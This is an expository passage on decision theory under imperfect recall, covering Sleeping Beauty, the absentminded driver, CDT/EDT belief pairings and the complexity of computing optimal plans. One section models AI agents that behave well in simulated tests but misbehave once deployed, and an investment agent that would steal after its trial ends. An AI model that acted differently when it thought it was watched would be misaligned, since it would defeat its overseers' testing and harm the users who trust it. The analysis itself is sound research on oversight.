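The same point applies to a game that James Shaw designed as an argument for halfing. Beauty wakes once on Heads and four times on Tails. On Heads, Left pays $400 and Right pays $200. On Tails, she gets $200 if she always presses Right, or if she presses Left on Monday and Right on some later day, and $100 otherwise. A thirder who follows CDT gives Heads a probability of 1/5. If she expects to press Left on all other days, she values Left at $160 and Right at $180. If she expects to press Right on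 all other days, she values Left at $180 and Right at $200. She therefore always presses Right and gets $200, although always pressing Left has an expected value of $250 beforehand.

Shaw concluded that the thirder decides wrongly, but he did not allow Beauty to randomise. If she can, her best plan is to press Left with probability about 0.91, which is worth about $252, and the thirder has no reason to depart from it. Always pressing Right is also still an equilibrium. The game shows that she has difficulty coordinating the four choices she faces if the coin lands Tails, and it is poor evidence about how likely Heads is.

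A variant of *Three Awakenings* shows even more clearly that good results needn't come from good beliefs. A biased coin leads to the original game 99 per cent of the time. Otherwise Beauty still wakes three times, but gets $100 for each press of Left. If she has the correct probabilities, she presses Right and averages $99. If she has them reversed, she is almost certain that each press of Left earns $100, so she presses Left and averages $201, but nobody would recommend the false belief for that reason.

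### When payoffs add up

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* responds by considering only additive games, which meet two conditions. First, Beauty's acts don't change how often she wakes or what she knows at later wakings. Second, changing her act at one waking changes her total payoff by the same amount whatever she does at the others. Hitchcock's bets meet both conditions. The contract fails the second, because signing at one waking lowers her total by 10 if she doesn't sign at the other but raises it by 9 if she does.

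In an additive game, the ex ante value of a plan is the sum of separate contributions from the information sets. The contribution of each set is the sum, over the wakings in it, of

probability of the course of events × payoff of her act at that waking.

A thirder who follows CDT maximises this sum divided by the expected number of wakings in the set. She can't change that number, so she also maximises the contribution. Doing so at every information set gives her the highest possible total. The paper concludes that CDT with thirding always maximises ex ante value in additive games. CDT with halfing fails to do so in the game in which Left pays 3.

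The slope formula shows why restricting the games to additive ones helps. Inferior equilibria appeared above because ex ante value contained products of the plan's probabilities, so changing one probability affected the value of changing another. Additive games contain no such products, so the slope for each act stays the same however far the plan moves, and a plan that no small change can improve is optimal. CDT with thirding is therefore strongly time consistent in additive games, and since Beauty can decline every bet, she is safe from Dutch books.

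EDT with double halfing does equally well in additive games if it treats a choice as evidence only about wakings with the same information. If it also treats the choice as evidence about other wakings, it can fail even when no Dutch book is possible. In the paper's example, a three-sided coin is tossed. Beauty wakes once in the first room on Heads, once in the second on Tails, and once in each on Edge. Pressing Left pays 3 on Heads or Tails, and pressing Right pays 2 at each waking on Edge. Beforehand, always pressing Left is worth 2/3 × 3 = 2, and always pressing Right is worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3. When she wakes in the first room, she can rule out Tails, so Heads and Edge have probability 1/2 each. If she expects to choose alike in both rooms, she values Left at 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 and Right at 1/2 × 4 = 2. She therefore presses Right, and does the same in the second room.

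The condition about later knowledge is hard to relax. An act that pays nothing now might still be valuable because it lets Beauty choose better at a later waking. If several acts combined to produce that benefit, the problem of *Three Awakenings* would return even though the direct payments were additive. The theorem also leaves open whether some other natural class of games would favour halfing, though according to the paper such a class is unlikely to be more compelling than additive games.

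### The pairings compared

In the table, "bets that add up" are bets in additive games. Every scheme is fair and lets the agent decline at no cost, and the agent may randomise.

| Rule | Never departs from a best plan (weak) | Also departs from all other plans (strong) | Safe from sure loss if bets add up | Safe from sure loss if bets interact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | Yes | Only in special cases | Yes | No |
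| EDT with double halfing, evidence only about identical wakings | Yes | Only in special cases | Yes | No |
| EDT with double halfing, evidence about similar wakings too | No | No | No | No |
| EDT with single halfing | No | No | No | No |
| EDT with thirding | No | No | No | No |
| CDT with single or double halfing | No | No | No | No |
| Decline every bet | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The special cases include additive games for the first two rows and every game with a single information set for EDT with double halfing. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* defends the pairing in the fourth row. That pairing loses to Draper and Pust's bet once Beauty knows it is Monday.

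An agent could also work out the best plan at the start and follow it whatever it later believed. It would pass every test in the table without forming any beliefs about where it is, but it would have to act against its present judgement whenever that disagreed with its earlier one.

### Must a later choice answer to an earlier plan?

DiGiovanni thinks rationality doesn't require anyone to do that. In an essay that builds on Hedden's view of rationality, he treats a person today and the same person tomorrow as two decision makers. They mostly share their values but have different evidence, and no viewpoint has authority over both. On this view, tomorrow's self ought to do what is best given its own values and evidence, even if the two decisions together produce a sure loss.

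DiGiovanni's main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with glass boxes. A predictor puts a million dollars in the large box only if it foresees that the chooser will leave the small box when she sees both full. Beforehand, she wants to be someone who would leave it, but once she sees the million, taking both boxes gets her more. DiGiovanni argues that resolving to leave the small box no more obliges her later self than endorsing a social norm obliges other people. Ordinary resolutions succeed because something supports them when it is time to act. Someone who talks herself into going to the gym finds it easier to exercise once she is there, and someone who promises to keep a secret would feel guilty about telling it. It is hard to imagine feeling similar guilt about taking money one can see.

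He concedes that a person who really can bind her later self ought to do so if that avoids a loss. He also accepts that she may refuse a tempting first bet because she foresees what her later self will do with it, and that it may even be wise to convince herself that she should always keep to the plan that looked best at the start. But he suspects that people mistake intentions for commitments, and he objects to using the argument where no earlier self existed who could have wanted to bind a later one.

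Much of the conflict doesn't arise for the first two pairings in the table. When the absentminded driver follows CDT with thirding and keeps to his plan at an exit, he does so because no other option is better by his present beliefs, not because he defers to his earlier self in the bar. Someone who cares only about present reasons can therefore accept that these pairings are weakly time consistent without accepting a duty to be so.

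A similar reply may weaken the glass-box example. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a chooser in the ordinary version might be a simulation that the predictor runs to make its forecast. Suppose this is also true of the glass boxes, that the small box holds $1,000, and that the simulated chooser cares about what the real one receives. If she plans to leave the small box, thirding gives her an even chance of being the simulation when she sees both boxes full. Leaving the small box brings the real chooser $1,000,000 in either case. Taking both brings $1,001,000 if she is real, but only $1,000 if she is the simulation, because the real chooser then finds the large box empty. Taking both therefore averages $501,000, so under CDT she leaves the small box. If the predictor uses some other method and she is certain that the boxes are real, her two selves do disagree, and this reply fails.

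DiGiovanni's view is more favourable to an agent whose present judgement conflicts with the plan. For example, a driver who follows EDT with thirding and prefers 0.53 does nothing wrong by his own judgement at the exit. But DiGiovanni's concession about binding, like Hedden's standard, implies that an organisation that can rely on its members to follow its instructions ought to avoid instructions that lose money.

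The tests also assume that the agent cares about the same total at every waking. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* describes a Beauty who gets chocolate immediately after each correct press and doesn't care what happens on any other day. When she wakes, she therefore has no reason of her own to maximise a plan's total over the whole experiment.

The objection is strongest against requiring strong time consistency. On the road that pays 1, 0 and 2, a driver who is sure he will leave at the next exit does best to leave at this one. He could do better only by changing both choices, and under CDT he controls only one. If he had planned in the bar, he would have expected to drive on and had no reason to leave. But if he wakes on the highway with no plan and already expects to leave, it is hard to say what he has done wrong by taking the 1.

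## Building an agent that acts at many decision points

A driver who wakes on the highway without a plan can only go by how he expects himself to act. Someone who builds an agent is in a better position, because they can set the agent's plan, or the rule it will use to decide, before its first decision. The builder may also have a reason to make the agent forget.

### Agents that forget by design

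Privacy is one reason to build an agent that forgets. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical system that looks for blood donors. People may refuse to disclose an HIV infection unless the system deletes what it learns about anyone it rejects. Inventors have a similar problem, because they can't get funding without revealing their idea, and an investor who has heard it can use it without paying. An AI agent could assess the idea for the investor and forget it if the two sides reach no deal.

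This kind of forgetting makes random choice useful. Suppose one person in a group of four is a suitable donor, and the system can make two examinations but forgets any unsuitable person it has examined. If it plans to start with a particular person and that person is unsuitable, it has the same information as before, so it examines them again. Its chance of success is 1/4. If it picks at random each time, the chance is 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16. With a memory, it would examine two different people and succeed half the time.

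Random choice also helps the company whose phones can't communicate, as long as each copy of the program draws independently. If every copy starts its random number generator from the same seed, they all make the same draws, and the company is no better off than the driver who tosses a single coin in the bar.

A tester may also want an agent to forget. The tester can run the agent in simulation before real use and reject it if it misbehaves. This works only if the agent can't tell the simulation from reality, so it must not remember how many simulations it has been through. Volkswagen defeated emissions tests with software that recognised when a car was being tested.

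Tewolde and colleagues give an example with numbers. Once in real use, the agent gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. The tester runs a simulation with probability 4/5 and otherwise deploys the agent. If the agent behaves well in the simulation, he makes the same random choice again, but after two simulations he always deploys it. If it misbehaves in a simulation, it gets nothing. Let p be the probability that the agent behaves well at any decision point. Its ex ante value is

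(1/5 + 4/25 × p + 16/25 × p²) × (10 − 9p).

The first bracket is the probability that the agent reaches real use, and the second is its expected value once it does. Always misbehaving is worth 2 and always behaving well is worth 1. The best plan is to behave well with probability 0.55, which is worth about 2.43.

The tester can improve on this by running more simulations. If he always runs exactly two, the agent's value is p² × (10 − 9p), and its best p rises to 0.74. If he always runs nine, the value is p⁹ × (10 − 9p), which is highest at p = 1, so even an agent that would like to misbehave does best by never misbehaving. The result is less clear when the tests cover several situations, because an agent may behave well in one in the hope of reaching another where misbehaving gains it more.

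### Fixing the whole plan

The most direct design is to compute the plan with the highest ex ante value and have the agent follow it. Such an agent passes both tests without any beliefs about where it is. But if the designer has left a situation out of the decision tree, the plan gives no instruction for it, and if the designer has the probabilities wrong, the agent won't correct them.

Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory leads to similar choices, but the agent doesn't have to plan beforehand. The agent uses the initial probabilities of the possible worlds, works out which other decisions are linked to its own, and chooses as if it controlled all of them. It assigns no probabilities to being at one place or another.

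Suppose Beauty can buy a ticket at each waking that costs c and pays 1 if the coin landed Tails. If she cares about her total winnings, always buying is worth

−1/2 × c + 1/2 × 2 × (1 − c) = 1 − 1.5c,

so she buys if the price is below 2/3, as a thirder who follows CDT would. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, the 2 drops out and she buys only below 1/2. On Armstrong's approach, the gap between these two prices comes from what she values, and she doesn't have to settle whether Heads has probability 1/2 or 1/3.

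The theory also handles Conitzer's coloured rooms. If Beauty links her choices in the white and black rooms and keeps Sunday's probabilities, she values always accepting the room bet at −3 and refuses it. But she still needs some way to tell which decisions are linked, and without a clear one the theory gives no clear recommendation.

The main drawback of finding the best plan is the amount of computation it can take. With perfect recall, a computer can find the plan in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the tree. With imperfect recall, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every yes-or-no problem for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of a "yes". Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-hard problems.

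A 2023 proof by Tewolde and colleagues shows why finding the best plan is hard. Take a list of logical conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", each with three variables. Deciding whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every condition is a standard NP-hard problem. Now pick one condition at random and ask the agent for the truth value of each variable in it. The agent can't tell which condition it is and forgets its earlier answers, so all the decision points about A form one information set. The agent gets 1 if its answers satisfy the condition. A plan is worth 1 only if its answers satisfy every condition, so anyone who could find the best plan could also solve the logical problem.

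This agent never visits an information set twice, so the problem is NP-hard even without absentmindedness. Absentmindedness alone is also enough to make it NP-hard, even when the agent has a single information set and the tree is very shallow.

Settling for a nearly best plan doesn't help much either. An agent that answers at random satisfies a condition on three different variables 7/8 of the time. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that a theorem of Johan Håstad makes it NP-hard to distinguish a tree in which some plan achieves a target from one in which every plan falls short by a fixed amount, for any amount below 1/8 of the range of payoffs. These are worst-case results, and a designer with a small tree can often compute the best plan.

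### Re-deciding with EDT and double halfing

An agent can instead choose afresh at each decision point. It can then use what its designer learned or added after the first plan, if its tree is up to date. It also needs a good starting plan, because EDT with double halfing and CDT with thirding both keep to an optimal plan if they start with one, but may also keep to a worse one.

An agent that follows EDT with double halfing replaces its mixture of acts at the current information set with the best available mixture, holding its choices elsewhere fixed. With only one information set, this leads to a best plan, so the tested agent ends up behaving well with probability 0.55, wherever it starts.

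An agent with more information sets can get stuck on a worse strategy. Tewolde and colleagues use a small example in which the agent chooses left or right twice and has forgotten its first choice by the time it makes the second. It gets 2 for choosing right twice, 1 for left twice and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to choose left at one point, its best choice at the other is also left. This holds even if choosing right twice is worth a million, so the amount the agent can miss out on has no limit.

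A designer can look for such traps by listing the payoffs that depend on choices at more than one information set, then testing changes at those sets together. Here, changing both choices to right gives the better plan. The same check also detects the trap in Beauty's two-room contract. It takes a lot of computation if many choices must change together, because ten information sets with two acts each allow 1,024 combinations.

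The designer must also specify what the agent may infer from one choice about its choices at other decision points. To avoid Conitzer's coloured-room Dutch book, the agent must treat its choice as evidence only about its choices at points where it has identical information. This restriction may seem artificial when the same code controls both rooms, but the designer can account for that connection when choosing the starting plan, before the agent has seen any colour.

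The agent can find an equilibrium by going through its information sets in turn and replacing its mixture at each with the best one given its mixtures at the others. Every replacement raises the ex ante value. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the agent ignores gains smaller than 0.01, it stops after at most 100 replacements.

Finding each replacement may be hard, because the agent has to maximise a polynomial, which can have many peaks. Tewolde and colleagues show that if the number of acts per information set stays below a fixed limit, the whole search takes polynomial time at this sort of rough precision. For very fine precision, they show that the search is complete for PLS (polynomial local search), meaning that it is one of the hardest problems in that class. Problems in PLS ask for an option that no neighbouring option improves on. Each step of the search is quick, but the number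 of steps may be enormous. Without a limit on the number of acts, even rough precision cannot be reached in polynomial time in general, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised method that never gives a wrong answer.

### Re-deciding with CDT and thirding

An agent that follows CDT with thirding only has to work out and compare the values of the acts at its current information set. It doesn't need to search through mixtures, and in additive games it always arrives at a best plan.

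Under CDT with thirding, the values of acts are proportional to the slopes of ex ante value, so a computer can search for equilibria by gradient ascent. It starts with some plan, computes the slopes, shifts a little probability towards the acts with the largest slopes, and repeats. The procedure stops only at KKT points, which are the equilibria of CDT with thirding.

For the absentminded driver, whose value is 4p − 3p², the slope is 4 − 6p. If the computer starts at p = 0.5 and repeatedly adds a tenth of the slope to p, then p goes to 0.6, 0.64, 0.656, and so on, approaching the best plan, p = 2/3.

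The result can depend on the starting point. On the road with payoffs 1, 0 and 2, the slope of the expected payoff is 4p − 1. If the computer starts at p = 0.2, it moves down to p = 0, where the driver always leaves and gets 1. If it starts at p = 0.3, it moves up to p = 1, where he gets 2.

The tested agent has the same problem. Suppose it expects to misbehave at every other decision point. Misbehaving now is worth 1/5 × 10 = 2. Behaving well is worth 1/5 × 1 if this is real use. If this is a first simulation, the agent then has a 1/5 chance of going straight into real use, where it expects to misbehave and get 10. Behaving well is therefore worth

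1/5 × 1 + 4/5 × 1/5 × 10 = 1.8.

The agent has no reason to change, although the best plan would give it 2.43 instead of 2.

A designer should therefore run the search from many starting points, compare the ex ante values of the resulting plans and give the agent the best one. Every copy must get the same plan, because each relies on the others to follow it. The designer should also let the agent randomise. Otherwise, like the driver without a coin, it may be unable to settle on any act.

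Tewolde and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium of this pairing is complete for the class CLS (continuous local search). This class contains problems of improving a smooth function step by step on a bounded region until no small step helps. A solution always exists, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one to many digits. At rough precision, gradient ascent takes only polynomial time. The problem is probably easier than finding the best plan, because a problem in CLS can't be NP-hard unless a widely held belief about NP is false.

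The proof that the search belongs to CLS requires an easily computed lower limit on how often the agent visits any information set that it visits at all. The driver's road and Beauty's experiment both meet this condition. The condition matters because the agent's values on arrival equal the slopes divided by the average number of visits per run. If the agent visits an information set once in a million runs, an error of 0.001 in the slope becomes an error of 1,000 in the value on arrival.

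In their 2024 paper, Tewolde and colleagues drop the condition by measuring errors in ex ante value instead. They argue that this suits AI agents, whose choices should be judged by their effect on the total. But an ex ante tolerance of 0.001 allows an agent to choose an act that is worse by 1 in a situation that comes up once in a thousand runs. If that situation is an emergency, the designer may want to check it separately.

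### How well the search works in practice

In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments, using 61 problems they generated, some with millions of decision points. In one type of problem, an agent faced tests in simulation. In another, it had to find suitable candidates and forget the unsuitable ones. The third type consisted of random trees. They compared Gurobi, a commercial program that looks for the best plan and can prove that it is the best, with several methods that look only for an equilibrium of CDT with thirding.

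Regret matching, one family of these methods, had rarely been used outside two-player zero-sum games. At each information set, it keeps a tally for each act of how much better that act would have done than the current mixture. It then chooses acts in proportion to their tallies, ignoring negative ones. A variant, regret matching plus, resets negative tallies to zero after every round.

The driver's problem shows how this works, with no step size to choose. If we don't yet divide by the expected number of visits, as thirding requires, leaving is worth 4p and driving on is worth 4 − 2p. At p = 1/2 these are 2 and 3, and the mixture is worth 2.5. Driving on gets a tally of 0.5 and leaving gets 0, so p becomes 1. Leaving is now worth 4 and the mixture 2, so the tally for leaving rises to 2 while the tally for driving on stays at 0.5, and p falls to 0.2. The next two values of p are 0.656 and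 0.664, which are close to 2/3.

| Method | Problems on which it converged in time | Problems on which no method found a better value |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad (gradient ascent with adaptive steps) | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching plus | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Gurobi worked only on the smaller problems, up to about 100,000 nodes in the simulation tests and 20,000 in the rest. The other methods often handled trees with millions of nodes. The comparison somewhat favours gradient ascent and AMSGrad, because the experimenters tried 4 settings for gradient ascent and 27 for AMSGrad and reported the best result for each. Regret matching has no settings to tune.

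Fast convergence didn't always lead to a good plan. On a search problem with 2.2 million nodes, AMSGrad converged in 23 minutes to a plan worth 15.87. Regret matching plus took more than three hours but found one worth 16.36.

In the paper's detailed results, the equilibrium methods found a best plan in every case where Gurobi finished and could confirm it. This is encouraging, but those were the small problems. The paper also constructs trees on which gradient ascent and regret matching both end up arbitrarily far below the best plan. It cites a later proof that a slightly modified form of regret matching plus always approaches a KKT point, while plain regret matching can take exponentially long.

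### What a memory would be worth

Before optimising a forgetful agent, a designer might ask how much it would gain by remembering. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure this as the agent's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without. Perfect recall here restores only information the agent once had. With it, the absent-minded driver would get home every time and earn 4 instead of 4/3, a ratio of 3.

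The ratio can be much larger. In one example, an agent has to choose left several times and then right the same number of times, and any mistake ends the game with a payoff of 0. An agent with a memory always gets a payoff of 1, but an agent without one can do no better than choose at random at every step, which gives it a 1 in 1,024 chance of success over ten steps.

If a single agent is never absentminded and chance plays no part, memory does not increase its payoff, because the agent can work out from its own plan what it must have done. In other cases, the exact ratio of the payoff with memory to the payoff without it is NP-hard to compute, but upper limits are easier to find. For a tree without chance events, suppose the agent randomizes, using each act in the proportion required by the path to the highest payoff. If it completes that path with probability p, memory can multiply its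 payoff by at most 1/p. The driver's way home requires one act of each kind in two visits, so an even mixture gets him there with probability 1/4, and memory can multiply his payoff by at most 4.

When other people respond to an agent, giving it a memory can leave everyone worse off. Berker and colleagues describe Alice, who is considering letting an investment program called Bobble manage her money after a free trial. Bobble could steal the money. If it can't tell whether the trial is over, it behaves well throughout, because it would probably be caught if it cheated during the trial. Alice can then trust it, and both gain. If Bobble remembers the trial, it will behave well until the trial ends and then steal. Alice foresees this and keeps her money.

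A tester has the same reason to withhold memory. If he always runs two simulations, an agent that remembers them behaves well twice and then misbehaves for a payoff of 10. Without that memory, it can get at most about 1.83.

Even a single agent may do worse with a memory if it re-decides at each point. The extra information sets can create new inferior equilibria, in which the agent never reaches the situation that would reveal its mistake. Berker and colleagues rule this out by requiring the plan to hold up when the agent gives every act at least a tiny probability, so that it occasionally reaches every situation. Only the best plans pass this check if the agent has perfect recall, but inferior plans may still pass if its memory is partial.

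### Several agents

In 2024, Tewolde and colleagues extended the theory to settings where a designer's agent shares its world with others that have different aims. The usual solution for several players is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing its whole plan while the others keep to theirs. With imperfect recall, a Nash equilibrium may not exist.

In their example, a forgetful penalty taker picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again as she kicks. She can shoot only if her two picks agree, and then she wants the goalkeeper to jump the other way. Neither player can favour a side without being exploited, so both would have to choose left and right with equal probability. But her two picks would then disagree half the time, and she would do better to pick left both times. The goalkeeper would respond by jumping left, and she would want to change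 again.

Even mixing is still an equilibrium under both pairings, because she gains nothing by changing only one of her picks. The pairings differ if she also can't tell the first pick from the second. Under EDT with double halfing, she would then consider changing both, and for some payoffs no equilibrium exists. CDT with thirding always has one. The proof, which goes back to Lambert, Marple and Shoham, uses a rule that raises the probability of every act that would do better than the current mixture. Because the rule is continuous, it must leave some set of plans unchanged, and these plans form an equilibrium.

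| | Best plan, or Nash equilibrium for several agents | EDT with double halfing | CDT with thirding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, rough precision | NP-hard | Polynomial time if each information set has few acts | Polynomial time |
| One agent, fine precision | NP-hard | PLS-complete if each information set has few acts | CLS-complete |
| Several agents | May not exist | May not exist | Always exists; PPAD-complete to find |

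The problem of finding a Nash equilibrium in ordinary games with perfect recall is also in PPAD, so forgetting makes CDT's equilibria no harder to find than Nash equilibria in those games. Just deciding whether an equilibrium of either of the other two kinds exists would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly.

Plans that satisfy CDT are easier to find, and Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this makes CDT the better choice for agents with limited computing power. It is an advantage, particularly for agents that must re-decide quickly or deal with others. But the search is easier partly because CDT accepts some inferior plans that EDT would reject. A designer with time to compute in advance can use CDT with thirding to find candidate plans, then check whether any could be improved by changing every choice at an information set together.

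### Agents that others predict

One way to predict an agent is to test it in simulation, but some predictors don't run the agent, and others are often wrong. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a CDT agent can still follow the best plan in such cases if it gives some probability to being part of the prediction.

In Newcomb's problem with $1,000 in the small box and a predictor who is right 75 per cent of the time, someone who plans to take only the closed box can expect 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000. Someone who plans to take both can expect $1,000 + 0.25 × $1,000,000 = $251,000.

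We can model this predictor as tossing a fair coin. On Heads, he fills the closed box with probability 1/2. On Tails, he simulates the chooser and fills the box only if the simulation takes the closed box alone. He is right half the time on Heads and always on Tails, so his overall accuracy is 75 per cent.

The chooser is now in Beauty's position, because she decides once on Heads and twice on Tails. Thirding gives her a probability of 1/3 of being the simulation. If she is, taking only the closed box earns the real chooser $1,000,000 more. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. Under CDT, taking only the closed box is therefore better by

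1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667,

provided that a simulated chooser cares about what the real one receives. Halfing with an even split gives her only a 1/4 chance of being the simulation, but this is still enough to favour the closed box.

The belief rules disagree when the predictor is barely better than chance. Suppose he simulates the chooser with probability s and otherwise fills the box at random. Beforehand, planning to take only the closed box is better by s × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so it is the best plan if s is above 0.001. Thirding gives the simulation a probability of s ÷ (1 + s), and the advantage under CDT is

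(s × $1,000,000 − $1,000) ÷ (1 + s),

which is positive in exactly the same cases. Halfing gives the simulation a probability of s ÷ 2, so the chooser takes both boxes unless s is above about 0.002. Between these two values, CDT with halfing departs from the best plan.

Other kinds of dependence are harder to model with simulations. In another example from Cooper and colleagues, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora has to decide twice, with a drug that makes her forget in between, and she counts as loyal only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both are loyal, 5 if only Theodora is, 2 if neither is, and 0 if only Dorothea is. She thinks that if she stays silent with probability p, Theodora will stay silent each time with probability

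F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − 4/3 × p³.

Simulations can reproduce this exactly. At each decision, Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea, then does what most of them choose with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. This makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so by thirding, Dorothea assigns a probability of only 1/7 to being real.

Dorothea's expected payoff is 3 × F(p)² + 2 − 2p. It reaches its maximum of about 2.19 when she stays silent with probability of about 0.88, and CDT with thirding gives her no reason to depart from this. But always testifying is also an equilibrium, and it is worth only about 2.08. If all the simulations testify, changing one of them doesn't change the majority, so Dorothea sees no benefit in being the only one to stay silent. An agent that others predict therefore needs a well-chosen starting plan as much as the driver does.

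A finite number of simulations can reproduce only certain polynomials. In a second version, Theodora stays silent each time with probability √(0.8p + 0.1), which isn't a polynomial. Cooper and colleagues show that simulations can approximate any continuous dependence arbitrarily closely. They also define a belief rule, "generalised generalised thirding", that needs no simulations and applies whenever the dependence is differentiable (has a definite slope at every point). Under this rule, an agent that follows CDT never has a reason to depart from a best plan.

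A slope is enough because CDT with thirding responds only to the effects of small changes in a plan. At p = 0.5, for example, the slope of √(0.8p + 0.1) is about 0.57, so if Dorothea raises p by 0.01, Theodora's probability of staying silent rises by about 0.0057. Beliefs that weight this effect correctly are enough to test the plan p = 0.5, whatever Theodora would do if Dorothea's plan were very different.

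The method fails if the prediction changes abruptly as the chooser's probabilities vary. Cooper and colleagues report that in some such cases no reasonable way of forming self-locating beliefs makes CDT compatible with the best plan. A simple case suggests why. Suppose the predictor can read the chooser's probabilities and fills the closed box if she will take only that box with a probability of at least 1/2. Her best plan is to take only the closed box with probability exactly 1/2, which earns her $1,000,000 and, half the time, another $1,000.

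To keep to this mixture under CDT, she must value both acts equally. If she thinks she might be a simulation whose choice fills the box, her probability of being one must be 1/1001 for the chance of gaining $1,000,000 to balance the chance of losing $1,000. If the small box held $2,000, the best plan would be the same, but she would need a probability of 1/501. Her belief about whether she is a simulation would then depend on how much money is in the small box, which seems unreasonable.

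A builder who fixes the whole plan avoids this difficulty, because the plan can specify 1/2 without any beliefs to support it. But the plan must be in place before the predictor examines the agent. Cooper and colleagues note that if the predictor relies on the chooser's DNA at birth, CDT recommends at any later time that she plan to take both boxes, because her plan can no longer affect the forecast. Even if the builder acts early enough, there may be no best plan. If the predictor fills the box only when the chooser's probability of taking just that box is strictly above 1/2, she can always gain a little by moving the probability closer to 1/2, but she loses the million if it reaches 1/2.
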